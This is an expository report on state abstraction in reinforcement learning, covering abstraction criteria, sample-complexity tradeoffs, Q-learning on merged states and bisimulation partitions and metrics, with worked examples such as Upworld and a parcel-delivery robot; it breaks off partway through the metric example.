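# State abstraction in reinforcement learning: how merging states affects the samples needed and the performance reached

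## Markov decision processes, merged states and the two costs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation. State abstraction means treating several situations as one. For example, a cleaning robot might ignore the colour of the carpet, and a game-playing program might store a board position and its mirror image as a single entry.

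A task described by twenty yes-or-no facts has more than a million possible states, and each further fact doubles the number. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) gives the example of a robot that picks up and places objects, where the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. An agent that merges states has fewer to learn about, but it may merge states that call for different actions.

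State abstraction is older than reinforcement learning. In the 1970s the operations researchers Bennett Fox and Ward Whitt studied how much a planner loses by solving a coarser version of a sequential decision problem. In the 1990s AI researchers applied the idea to automated planning and to agents that learn about their environment from experience.

### The decision problem

The standard model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In this report, rewards lie between 0 and 1.

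A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value, so with γ = 0.95 a reward fourteen steps off is worth about half. It also keeps the total finite, since an agent that earns 1 at every step for ever collects 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.95. V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward from starting in s and following π. V*(s) is the most that any policy can achieve from s. Q*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward of taking action a in s and acting optimally from then on. The Bellman equation ties these quantities together:

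Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′), where V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a).

Every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that assigns a single action to each state (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*). An agent that knows Q* can find such a policy by choosing the action with the highest Q* value in each state.

A machine has two states, worn and repaired, and γ = 0.9. Once repaired, it earns 1 per step for ever, whatever the operator does, so V*(repaired) = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Running the worn machine earns 0.5 and leaves it worn, while repairing it earns nothing and succeeds with probability 0.8. If repairing is the better action, then V*(worn) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × V*(worn)), which gives V*(worn) = 7.2/0.82 = 8.78. Running the worn machine once before repairing it is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 8.78 = 8.40, so repairing it immediately is better.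 Running it for ever is worth 5.

### Merging states

A state abstraction φ is a function that sends each state of the original MDP, a ground state, to a group, or abstract state. Turning the groups into a smaller MDP takes one more decision, because the members of a group may earn different rewards and lead to different places. The usual answer, which Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman adopt, is to average. A weighting function ω gives each ground state a share of its group, with the shares in a group adding up to 1. For a group g, the abstract reward and the abstract transition probabilities are then

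R_φ(g, a) = Σ_(s in g) ω(s) R(s, a),

T_φ(g′ | g, a) = Σ_(s in g) ω(s) Σ_(s′ in g′) T(s′ | s, a).

The abstract MDP is an ordinary MDP, so any planning method can solve it. The solution is a policy π_φ over groups. The agent applies it in the ground MDP by looking up the group of its current state, π(s) = π_φ(φ(s)), so it follows the same policy in every state of a group. The value loss is V*(s) − V^π(s), with both values taken in the ground MDP because the value of π_φ in the abstract MDP can be very inaccurate.

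For example, suppose the machine's two states are merged into one group with equal weights. Running then earns 0.75 on average and repairing earns 0.5, and every transition leads back to the same group. The abstract MDP therefore favours running and values it at 0.75/(1 − 0.9) = 7.5. An operator who follows this policy runs the worn machine for ever and gets 5 when 8.78 was possible, a value loss of 3.78. Other weights do not help. If the worn state has share w, running earns 1 − 0.5w and repairing earns 1 − w, so running earns more for every w above zero. "Always repair" is optimal in both states and is still possible after the merge, but the abstract MDP does not favour it because a single state cannot represent how repairing changes the machine's state.

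Merging states can also destroy the Markov property. *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Starre, Loog and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with four ground states and a single action. States 1 and 2 are merged into group A, while states 3 and 4 each form their own group, B and C. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, and for state 2 these probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to state 1, and C to state 2.

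Suppose an agent observes only the letters and takes the same action each time it visits A. It moves to B with probability 0.6 if it has just come from B, and with probability 0.4 if it has just come from C. The merged process is therefore not Markov, because the next transition depends on more than the current letter. The abstract MDP with equal weights uses a probability of 0.5 on every visit, which is the long-run average but not the true probability on any single visit. Successive outcomes are also dependent. Starting from state 1, the chance that the first two departures from A both lead to B is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The overall probability that the second departure leads to B is 0.52, so the chance would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 if the outcomes were independent. Many proofs that an agent can learn a model by counting transitions assume independent outcomes, and Starre and colleagues show that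 these proofs do not carry over directly to merged states.

None of this happens when all states in a group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of reaching each group, a condition known as bisimulation. Otherwise the weights matter, and a learning agent's behaviour determines them, since each ground state's weight is the fraction of the agent's visits to the group that fell on that state.

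### Learning from experience

An agent that knows T and R can compute Q* without acting, but a reinforcement learner starts without them and must learn from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) measure how much experience this takes using a definition of sample complexity that Sham Kakade introduced in 2003. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of time steps at which its current policy is worth less than V*(s) − ε from the current state s, for a chosen tolerance ε. An algorithm is PAC-MDP (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its sample complexity stays below some polynomial in the number of states S, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). This definition limits the number of poor steps but not when they come or how poor each one is, so an algorithm may act well for a long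 time and still make mistakes later.

R-Max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced, is the standard example. It builds a model of the MDP by counting the outcomes of each state-action pair. In the discounted version that Strehl and colleagues analyse, any pair with fewer than m tries gets the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). After m tries, the algorithm instead computes the pair's value from the observed average reward and transition frequencies. The agent always follows the policy that looks best in this model. That policy either takes it to an under-explored pair, where it learns something, or stays among well-known pairs, where the model is accurate and the policy is close to optimal. Each pair needs its m tries only once, so exploration eventually ends. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the sample complexity is at most of order S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶). This guarantee assumes that the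 states the agent sees form an MDP, so it may not hold after states are merged.

Q-learning keeps no model at all. It holds a table with one estimate of Q* for each state-action pair. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it nudges one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)).

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an entry. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to Q* if the agent tries every state-action pair infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks suitably, but their result gives no bound for a finite amount of experience. Delayed Q-learning, a variant that collects m outcomes for a pair before changing its entry, is PAC-MDP, with a bound of order SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸).

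Both bounds grow with the number of states because these algorithms treat states as unrelated, so the agent learns nothing about one state from its experience in another. If every state in an MDP has one action that is slightly better than the rest, the agent needs on the order of 1/ε² tries to identify it, and must do this separately in each state. R-Max's bound depends on S in a second way, because the algorithm must estimate the probability of reaching each of S possible next states, which makes its threshold m grow with S too.

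Strehl and colleagues prove that in the worst case every algorithm needs at least on the order of (SA/ε²) ln(S/δ) steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, raise this lower bound to about SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) and describe an algorithm that reaches it up to logarithmic factors, provided each action leads to at most two possible next states. The pattern is similar when the agent learns in K separate episodes of H steps each. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the experience needed then grows as SAH³/ε², and the regret, meaning the total reward the agent forgoes while learning, grows as √(SAH³K). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that model-based algorithms attain that regret up to logarithmic factors. An agent that knows nothing about how its states are related therefore cannot do better than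 experience in proportion to S, and reducing S is one of the few ways to need less.

### Upworld and the two costs

Abel and colleagues use a small grid called Upworld to show how much a merge can save. The grid has 10 rows and 4 columns. The agent starts in the lower left corner and can move left, right or up. It earns a reward, say 1, for each move that ends in the top row, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.95.

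Moving up is always optimal. From the top row or the row below it, the agent earns 1 at every step, so V* is 20. Each row further down delays the reward by one step and multiplies the value by 0.95, so V* is 19 in the eighth row, 18.05 in the seventh and 13.27 at the bottom. The four cells in a row have the same Q* for each action and lead to the same rows, so merging each row into one abstract state reduces 40 states to 10 without changing the value of the optimal policy. There would still be 10 abstract states if the grid were a thousand columns wide.

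| | Ground states | Merged rows |
|---|---|---|
| States | 40 | 10 |
| State-action pairs to learn | 120 | 30 |
| Value of the optimal policy from the start | 13.27 | 13.27 |

The saving in experience can be larger than the table suggests. For a learner that counts transitions and is not told that the grid is deterministic, a standard bound that Strehl and colleagues use for R-Max gives a number of tries that is enough to bring the estimated next-state probabilities for one state-action pair within a chosen distance of the truth. For a total absolute error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5 per cent, the bound gives about 6,100 tries per pair when there are 40 possible next states, and about 2,000 when there are 10. Over all pairs, the totals are roughly 740,000 and 60,000 tries, a factor of twelve. This experience reduces the estimation error, which comes from limited data and shrinks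 as the agent visits each abstract state more often. Merging speeds this up because every visit to a cell counts for its whole row.

The other cost is approximation error, the loss that comes from the merge itself. Suppose the grid is changed so that only one cell in the top row gives a reward, the one in the second column. From the lower left corner, the best plan is to step right once, go up nine times and stay there, which is worth 0.95⁹ × 20 = 12.6. An agent that has merged the cells of each row must take the same action in all of them, so if it steps right in the bottom row, it keeps stepping right and never climbs. Its best policy that fixes one action per row is to go straight up and then move right along the top, passing through the rewarding cell once and ending against the far wall. That is worth 0.95⁹, or 0.63, so the approximation error is about 12. A million more steps would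 give the agent more accurate estimates of each row's average behaviour but would not recover any of this loss, because the right action now depends on the column, which the agent's state no longer includes.

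## Deciding what merged states must have in common

Merging the cells within each row of Upworld did not reduce performance when every cell in the top row gave a reward, but it lost almost all of the performance when only one did. A designer therefore needs a test for which states may share a group. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorted the many tests that earlier researchers had proposed into five criteria, ordered from strict to loose. All five limit which states may be grouped, but none requires merging, so an agent that keeps every state separate satisfies them all.

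### The five criteria

Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, writes each criterion as a condition that must hold whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂). The strictest is equal model, which is bisimulation under another name. For every action a and every group g,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ_(s′ in g) T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ_(s′ in g) T(s′ | s₂, a).

When merged states have the same rewards and the same probabilities of reaching each group under each action, averaging leaves these numbers unchanged. The abstract MDP therefore has the right rewards and the right probabilities of reaching each group, whatever the weights.

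The next criterion is equal Q under every policy. Write Q^π(s, a) for the expected discounted reward of taking action a in s and following π afterwards. The condition is

Q^π(s₁, a) = Q^π(s₂, a) for every action a and every policy π.

Two states can have the same action values under every policy and still have different models. With γ = 0.9, a state that pays 0.9 and ends the task can be merged with a state that pays nothing now and 1 on the next step before ending, provided the agent's choices make no difference in either, because both are worth 0.9. The merged model no longer describes when rewards arrive, but it still gives the correct value of any policy.

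Equal Q* asks for agreement only about optimal behaviour:

Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a.

Suppose an action in s₁ leads to a junction with exits worth 1 and 0, and the same action in s₂ leads to a different junction with exits worth 1 and 0.5. An agent that always takes the better exit does equally well from both states, so the action has the same Q* value in each, and merging them preserves that value. A policy that takes the worse exit gets 0 from s₁ and 0.5 from s₂, so it cannot be evaluated correctly once the states are merged.

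Equal best action and value drops the actions that an optimal agent would not take. Some action a* must be optimal in every state of the group, and the states must have the same optimal value:

Q*(s₁, a*) = V*(s₁) = V*(s₂) = Q*(s₂, a*).

Equal best action, the loosest criterion, drops the value as well. Some action a* must satisfy

Q*(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a) for every state s in the group and every action a.

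The only remaining requirement is that some optimal policy takes the same action in every state of a group. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, had already proposed this condition under the name policy irrelevance. They describe a state by a list of variables and call some of them irrelevant if, once the other variables are fixed, one action is optimal whatever values the irrelevant ones take. One action must be optimal in every state of the group, and checking states two at a time does not guarantee that. Suppose left and right are both optimal in one state, only left in a second, and only right in a third. The first state could be grouped with either of the others, but the three cannot form one group.

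### Why each criterion implies the next

Li and colleagues prove that a merge that meets one criterion also meets all the looser ones. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* that the first step, from equal model to equal Q under every policy, is valid only if the policies are restricted to those that act the same way in merged states. Suppose that in each of two states, working gives a reward of 1, resting gives 0 and neither action moves the agent. The states have equal models once merged, because the rewards match and the agent never leaves the group. But if a policy works in the first state and rests in the second, the value of working is 10 in the first and 1 in the second when γ = 0.9.

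The implication holds for policies that act alike on merged states, and *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a version of it for the whole distribution of returns, not only the average. For the average, the proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, all values are zero. If the values over k steps agree within each group, the values over k + 1 steps do too, because merged states earn the same reward now and have the same chance of reaching each group. Letting k grow extends the result to Q^π.

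The second step, from equal Q-values under each policy to equal Q*, still holds when the policies are restricted to those that act alike within groups. Any such policy has Q-values that agree within groups, so the policy that is greedy with respect to them can also choose one action per group. Repeating this greedy step improves the policy or leaves its value unchanged, and there are finitely many policies, so the process ends at a policy that is optimal in the ground MDP. Q* is that policy's Q-function, so it also agrees within groups.

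If two states have the same Q* for every action, they have the same optimal value and the same best actions. They therefore also meet the weaker condition that requires only a shared best action.

### Planning on merged states

Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, report that the optimal policy of the abstract MDP is also optimal in the ground MDP under the first four criteria, but not always under equal best action. The reason is visible in one line of algebra. Suppose merged states share an optimal value, and call it v(g) for group g. If the planner uses v as its estimate of future value, the worth of action a in g is

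Σ_(s in g) ω(s) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(φ(s′))] = Σ_(s in g) ω(s) Q*(s, a).

For the shared best action, every term in the average is v(g), so the average is v(g). For any other action, no term exceeds v(g). Therefore v solves the Bellman equation of the abstract MDP, which has only one solution, and the planner finds a best action in every state with positive weight.

If merged states only have to share a best action, their values can differ, and then there is no single v(g) to put into the equation. This happens with the machine from the previous section, where repairing is optimal in both states but the states have different values.

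Jong and Stone give a smaller counterexample. Two variables, X and Y, define four states, and the agent has two actions, solid and dashed, named after arrows in a diagram. There is no discounting. From either state with X = 0, solid gives a reward of 0 and leads to a high-reward state, while dashed gives a reward of 1 and leads to a low-reward state. Both destinations have X = 1, and any action there ends the task. In the high-reward state, either action earns 3. In the low-reward state, solid earns 0 and dashed earns 1.

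From X = 0, the best plan starts with solid and earns 0 + 3 = 3, while starting with dashed earns 1 + 1 = 2. With X = 1, dashed is optimal in both states. The optimal action can therefore be chosen from X alone, and the criterion allows the states to be merged into two groups. If the high-paying state has weight w in its group, dashed earns 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w there. Solid earns 3w, which is never more, so the group is worth 1 + 2w. Both actions from X = 0 now lead to that group, which makes solid worth 1 + 2w and dashed worth 2 + 2w. The planner therefore prefers dashed by 1 for every w, and the agent collects 2 instead of the 3 available.

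Requiring merged states to have the same best action and value forbids this merge, because the two states with X = 1 are worth 3 and 1. It still allows a different pair of groups. The two states with X = 0 and the high-paying state are all worth 3 and have solid as a best action, so they can form one group, with the low-paying state on its own. In the resulting abstract MDP, solid is worth 3 and dashed is worth 2 + w, where w is now the weight of the high-paying state among the three. Planning therefore gives the correct result as long as all three states have positive weight.

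Andrew McCallum made the general point in 1995 that the distinctions an agent needs to represent an optimal policy may not be enough for it to learn one. Walsh and colleagues note that a method avoids this problem if it tries whole policies in the ground task and compares their totals. Jong and Stone's example has four policies over X, with totals of 3, 3, 2 and 1, and such a search would find one of the best two.

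### Q-learning on merged states

Q-learning can run on groups of merged states by keeping one table entry for each group and action, which every state in the group updates. Walsh and colleagues state that under the three strictest criteria, it converges to a policy that is optimal in the ground MDP. States in a group have the same Q*, so when the entries equal Q*, the average update is zero in every state. It therefore does not matter which states in a group the agent visits or how its behavior changes as it learns, though the usual conditions on exploration and the learning rate still apply. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) applies this theorem to robot manipulation by showing that its way of simplifying what the robot senses merges only states with equal Q*.

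Requiring merged states to share only their best action and its value gives a weaker result. The value of an inferior action may differ between merged states, so the entry for that action moves towards a different number depending on which state the agent is in. As the agent's behaviour changes, so does the mix of states it visits, and the entry may never converge. It does converge if the agent collects its experience with a fixed policy. The greedy policy is optimal whether or not the entry converges, because the entry is a mixture of values no higher than V*.

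When merged states need only share a best action, Q-learning can converge to a bad policy. In Jong and Stone's example, the agent learns to prefer the dashed action at X = 0, and more experience strengthens that preference, because both actions appear to lead to the same state and the dashed action gives more immediate reward.

### What the count on Upworld means

If merged states must have equal models, each of Upworld's 10 rows can form one group, but no two rows can be merged. Adjacent rows below the top two differ in V*, and the top two differ because a sideways move earns 1 in the top row and nothing in the row below. Requiring equal Q* also gives 10 groups. Requiring equal Q under every policy is stricter than equal Q* but looser than equal model, so it gives 10 as well.

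Merging cells that have the same best action and the same value for that action leaves 9 states. The top two rows can merge because their cells all have a value of 20 and moving up is optimal in both rows. Requiring only the same best action leaves 1 state, since moving up is optimal in every cell.

| Criterion | What survives | Groups on Upworld | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal model | Rewards and transitions | 10 | Optimal | Converges, optimal |
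| Equal Q under every policy | Value of any policy over groups | 10 | Optimal | Converges, optimal |
| Equal Q* | Q* | 10 | Optimal | Converges, optimal |
| Equal best action and value | Best action and V* | 9 | Optimal | May not settle, but greedy policy optimal |
| Equal best action | An optimal policy exists over the groups | 1 | Can fail | Can converge to a bad policy |

Merging all 40 cells of this grid into a single state can still work for a planner. With equal weights on the cells, moving up gives an average reward of 0.2 and moving sideways 0.1, so the planner chooses to move up, although it estimates the value as 0.2/0.05 = 4 when the true value from the start is 13.27. Merging them all is riskier for a learner. Once it has climbed to the top and stayed there, all its recent experience comes from cells where every action gives a reward of 1, so nothing in that experience favours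 moving up. If it drifts towards moving left and then has to restart from the lower left corner, it earns no reward.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale with 9 groups. If all the weight in the merged top group falls on the top row, moving left ties with moving up, and an agent in the row below that breaks the tie by moving left never reaches the top. The guarantee for merging states with the same best action and value therefore requires every merged state to keep some weight, or a stricter rule that merged states have exactly the same set of optimal actions.

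The gap between 10 and 1 is best read as the difference between representing a policy and learning it. One state is enough to represent "always go up", but learning that up is right requires some record of how far away the reward is, which the rows provide. The amount a task can shrink for a learner is therefore better measured by counting groups under a criterion that preserves values, which gives 9 or 10 here.

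The middle criteria differ much more on other tasks. Walsh and colleagues built a grid world whose state also includes a colour and a counter, each with d possible values. One action advances the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter, with a fixed penalty. Neither action helps the agent reach its goal. Without merging, the number of states grows as d². Their method merges states by dropping whole variables. Under equal Q*, it can drop the counter but must keep the colour, because the colour changes the penalty for a useless action, so the number of groups grows as d. Under equal best action and value, it drops both, and the number of groups does not depend on d. Under equal best action alone, it also drops the agent's vertical position, and planning with the resulting groups works badly.

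### Getting the criterion without solving the task first

Three of the five criteria are defined using Q* or V*, and an agent that knows Q* has already solved its task. Abel and colleagues raise this objection to exact abstraction in general, since finding the groups often means solving for optimal behaviour, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". They therefore relax equality to approximate equality, which is covered in the section on lost reward. Another option is to do this computation once and reuse the groups many times.

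Walsh and colleagues turn that reply into a procedure. An agent draws several source tasks from the same family as the tasks it will face later and solves each one. It then works out which state variables the chosen criterion needs in each solved task, keeps every variable that any of them needed, and ignores the rest when it learns a new task. The agent transfers the grouping rather than the values, which often depend on the size of the problem and transfer poorly. The convergence results above hold for the new task if there are enough source tasks. With only a few, or with an unusual new task, the procedure may drop a variable that matters. Keeping every variable that any source task needed guards against this, but it leaves the agent with a larger set of variables whenever one source task is odd.

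Jong and Stone's experiments show how hard the first step is in practice. Even in their four-state example, one run of Q-learning left values of 3.00 and 2.60 for two actions that are both worth 3. If these estimates were treated as exact, the agent would appear to need Y when it does not. Q-learning usually finds one good action and stops learning about the others that tie with it, but a test for irrelevance needs to detect those ties.

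They therefore ran Q-learning 25 times and treated each learned value as a random draw. For each candidate action, a statistical test measures the evidence that it is at least as good as every rival in every state of the proposed group. The candidate's score is the weakest evidence found, and the merge passes if the best candidate scores above 0.05. In the small example, the scores were 0.731 and 0.367 for dropping Y, and 0.001 and 0.000 for dropping X. A second method needs less experience but more computing. It builds a probability distribution over possible MDPs from the data, samples and solves many of them, and counts how often the candidate action is best.

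The larger problem tested was Taxi, which has 500 states. A taxi on a 5 × 5 grid collects a passenger from one of four landmarks and delivers them to another. The statistical test correctly detected that the passenger's destination does not affect the best action until the passenger is in the taxi. It also produced a few rules that were too broad, including a rule for when the agent could ignore the taxi's vertical position, which failed for one of the four destinations.

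Jong and Stone did not simply merge the states, partly because of faulty rules and partly because the destination changes the length of the trip, and so the value of the state, even when it does not change the best action. A merge that ignores the destination meets only the loosest criterion. Jong and Stone instead put each merge inside an option, an extended action that the agent can choose to start. While the option runs, the agent ignores the irrelevant variables. The option has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, so the agent can get out of a bad merge. Outside the option, the agent still sees the full state and can learn not to choose the option wherever it does badly.

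On 10 × 10 Taxi grids with new obstacles, agents with these options reached an optimal policy much faster than plain Q-learning, even though they had more values to estimate. However, the 25 source runs took about 75,000 steps each, or nearly 1.9 million in total, while the learning curves on the larger grids cover one million steps. An agent that will face only one new task would therefore do better to learn it directly.

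### Choosing a criterion

For planning with a known model, equal model is the natural criterion to start with, because a planner can check it from the rewards and transitions without solving the task (the next section gives the algorithm). If the planner will face a family of tasks and can solve a few in advance, equal best action and value gives the smallest abstract models that still guarantee an optimal plan.

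With a fixed dataset, what merged states must have in common depends on the goal. Estimating how well a given policy would perform requires only that merged states have equal Q-values under that policy, which usually allows far larger groups than requiring an equal model. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) defines this condition but warns that it is unclear how to find such groups, and that the merged data may no longer come from an MDP. The paper therefore turns to conditions on the model. For finding a better policy, equal Q* is the safe choice. Merging states with the same best action and the same optimal value also works if a single fixed policy collected the data and visited all the merged states, because the proportions of those states in the data then don't change.

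As an agent learns online, its behaviour changes, and so do the weights of the states in each group. Of the five criteria, equal Q* is the loosest under which Q-learning converges whatever the agent's behaviour, as long as it keeps exploring. Equal best action is suitable for online learning only with a safeguard, such as Jong and Stone's options, or with a method that scores whole policies.

Of the five criteria, only equal model gives much assurance that the groups will still work under new rewards. Its condition on transitions depends on the rewards only through the choice of groups, so the merge stays exact for any new reward that is the same across the states in each group. The other four criteria depend on values that a new reward changes, so the designer would have to test the groups again.

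## Finding states that behave alike: bisimulation partitions and distances

Bisimulation, the strictest of the five criteria, requires that, under every action, merged states earn the same reward and have the same probability of entering each group. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of a dishwashing robot in a kitchen with new wallpaper, which changes what the robot sees but nothing that matters to the task.

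The condition is circular, since it refers to the groups it is supposed to determine, and several groupings may satisfy it. But every MDP has exactly one coarsest bisimulation, which merges any two states that some bisimulation merges. Two states are bisimilar if the coarsest bisimulation puts them in the same group.

### Where the condition comes from

In 1960 John Kemeny and Laurie Snell studied when states of a Markov chain, a random process without actions, can be lumped together so that the result is still a Markov chain. Their condition, lumpability, is that all states in a lump have the same chance of moving to each lump. Around 1980 the computer scientists David Park and Robin Milner developed a similar idea, bisimulation, to decide whether two processes in a parallel program behave alike. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended it to probabilistic processes in 1991. *Model Minimization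 in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) applied it to MDPs, and Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig published a fuller theory in 2003.

*State-Similarity Metrics for Continuous Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, 2007) describes two simpler tests that Givan, Dean and Greig also considered. One merges states if every fixed sequence of actions produces the same distribution of rewards from each. This can merge states with different optimal values. Suppose one state leads with equal probability to one of two rooms. In the first room, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0, and in the second the rewards are swapped. Another state leads with equal probability to a room where both actions give 1 or a room where both give 0. Any fixed sequence gets 1 half the time from either state. But an agent that looks at the room before choosing gets 1 every time from the first state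 and only half the time from the second.

The other test merges states with the same V*. It fails because such states can have different best actions. Bisimulation avoids both problems.

### Splitting groups until they are stable

Dean and Givan's algorithm starts with groups that are too large and splits them only when it has to:

1. Put two states in the same group if they have the same reward for every action.
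2. Find a group whose members differ in their probability of entering some group under some action. Split it so that the members of each part have the same probability.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to split.

For example, a robot delivers parcels in a building with six places, and γ = 0.9. It can go or wait, and waiting leaves it where it is. At the desk, G, going earns 1 and keeps the robot there. Nothing else earns a reward. From either of the two doors to the desk, C and D, going reaches the desk with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot at the same door. From corridor A, going leads to C or D with probability 0.5 each. From corridor B, it leads to C with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.1. From the entrance, E, it leads to A or D with probability 0.5 each.

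| Reason for the split | Groups |
|---|---|
| Only G pays for going | {G}, {A, B, C, D, E} |
| Going enters {G} with probability 0.8 from C and D, and 0 from A, B and E | {G}, {C, D}, {A, B, E} |
| Going enters {C, D} with probability 1 from A and B, and 0.5 from E | {G}, {C, D}, {A, B}, {E} |

No further split is possible, so six states become four. Corridors A and B stay together even though they lead to door C with different probabilities, because C and D are in the same group.

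The algorithm never separates bisimilar states. Every group it forms is a union of groups in the coarsest bisimulation. If two states differ in their probability of entering such a union, they must differ for at least one of the groups inside it, so they cannot be bisimilar. The algorithm must stop because there are finitely many states. When it does, states in the same group no longer differ, so the partition is by definition a bisimulation.

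Each split adds at least one group, so the number of splits is smaller than the final number of groups. For an MDP stored as a table, the computation takes on the order of |A||S|³ operations, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. For Upworld, which has 40 cells and three actions, that is about 190,000 operations.

Many tasks have too many states to store in a table, so variables describe each state instead. Dean and Givan designed their algorithm to work on these descriptions without listing every state. In their example, three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, give eight states, and the reward is 1 when A is true. B affects the next value of A only when A is false, and C affects neither A nor B. The algorithm finds three groups: A true, A false with B true, and A false with B false.

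Finding the coarsest bisimulation from a description of this kind is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The hard part is keeping the description of each group as simple as possible. Dean and Givan show that a method can split groups more than necessary and still produce a correct, though larger, reduced MDP. For example, a method that can only drop whole variables drops C and keeps four groups instead of three.

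### Why the optimal value survives

Value iteration, a standard planning method, shows why solving the smaller MDP is enough. It starts with V₀ = 0 in every state and repeatedly computes

V_(n+1)(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_n(s′)],

which converges to V*. Run it on the ground MDP and on the abstract MDP at the same time. The induction that the previous section used for the value of a fixed policy works here too, so each ground state has the same value as its group after every round, and therefore in the limit. The best action for a group is also the best action for each of its members.

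In the delivery example, the four groups have values of 10 for the desk, 8.78 for the doors, 7.90 for the corridors and 7.51 for the entrance, which match the optimal values of the six places they contain.

*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that a merge is a bisimulation exactly when the Bellman update turns every function that is constant within each group into another such function. Updating the zero function gives R(s, a), so rewards must match within groups. Updating a function that is 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere gives R(s, a) plus γ times the probability of entering that group, so those probabilities must match too. If merged states only have equal Q*, the functions that value iteration computes before converging to Q* may not be constant within each group.

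### What a change of 0.01 does

In the original Upworld grid, the algorithm first forms three groups: the top row, the row below it and the eight rows that give no reward. It then splits one row at a time off the group of eight until it reaches the 10 groups counted earlier.

If every action in the top left cell earns 0.99 instead of 1, the first step separates this cell from the other three in its row. The second cell then splits off, because moving left from it leads to the changed cell, while moving left from the third or fourth does not. The third cell splits from the fourth in the same way. Moving up from the row below now leads to four different groups, so that row also splits into four, as does every row below it. The algorithm ends with each of the 40 cells in its own group.

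How much the partition splits depends on where the change is. If the bottom left cell gave a reward of 0.01 instead of 0, only the bottom row would split, leaving 13 groups, because that cell can't be reached from any higher row.

The optimal values hardly change. When the top left cell earns 0.99, its V* falls from 20 to 19.99, since the agent can leave it in one move by stepping right. The value of the start state falls by about 0.006.

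A learning agent would run into this problem constantly, because it estimates rewards and probabilities from samples, and two estimates are rarely equal. Allowing a small tolerance helps only once the estimates are good. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (2020) tested an approximate version of bisimulation on Column World, a grid with 30 rows and 3 columns that needs only three abstract states. The method did not merge any of the 90 states until its learned model was nearly perfect, which took more than 11,000 training examples.

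Allowing a tolerance also makes the computation harder. *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar and Mansour, 2003) proves that finding the smallest MDP equivalent to a given one within a tolerance ε is NP-hard, even when the original MDP is given as a table.

### A distance between states

Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance, called a bisimulation metric. Two states are close if, under every action, they earn similar rewards and lead to states that are themselves close:

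d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W_d(T(· | s, a), T(· | t, a)) ].

W_d is the Wasserstein distance, also known as the Kantorovich distance. It is the smallest total needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where moving an amount of probability p from state u to state v adds p × d(u, v) to the total. If two actions lead to different but nearly equivalent states, W_d is small because d is small between those states.

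*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that definitions of the metric vary. Ferns and colleagues multiply the reward term by 1 − γ, which keeps distances between 0 and 1. The definition used here omits this factor, so distances can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) and are in the same units as V*.

The distance appears on both sides of the equation, as V* does in the Bellman equation, and the same kind of method solves both. The method starts with d = 0 for every pair of states and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

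Suppose door D in the delivery example opens with probability 0.7 instead of 0.8. The exact algorithm then puts each of the six places in its own group. It separates C from D, and then A from B, because A and B lead to C with different probabilities.

After the first iteration, the distance is the largest difference in reward. It is 1 between the desk and any other place, and 0 between any two of the others.

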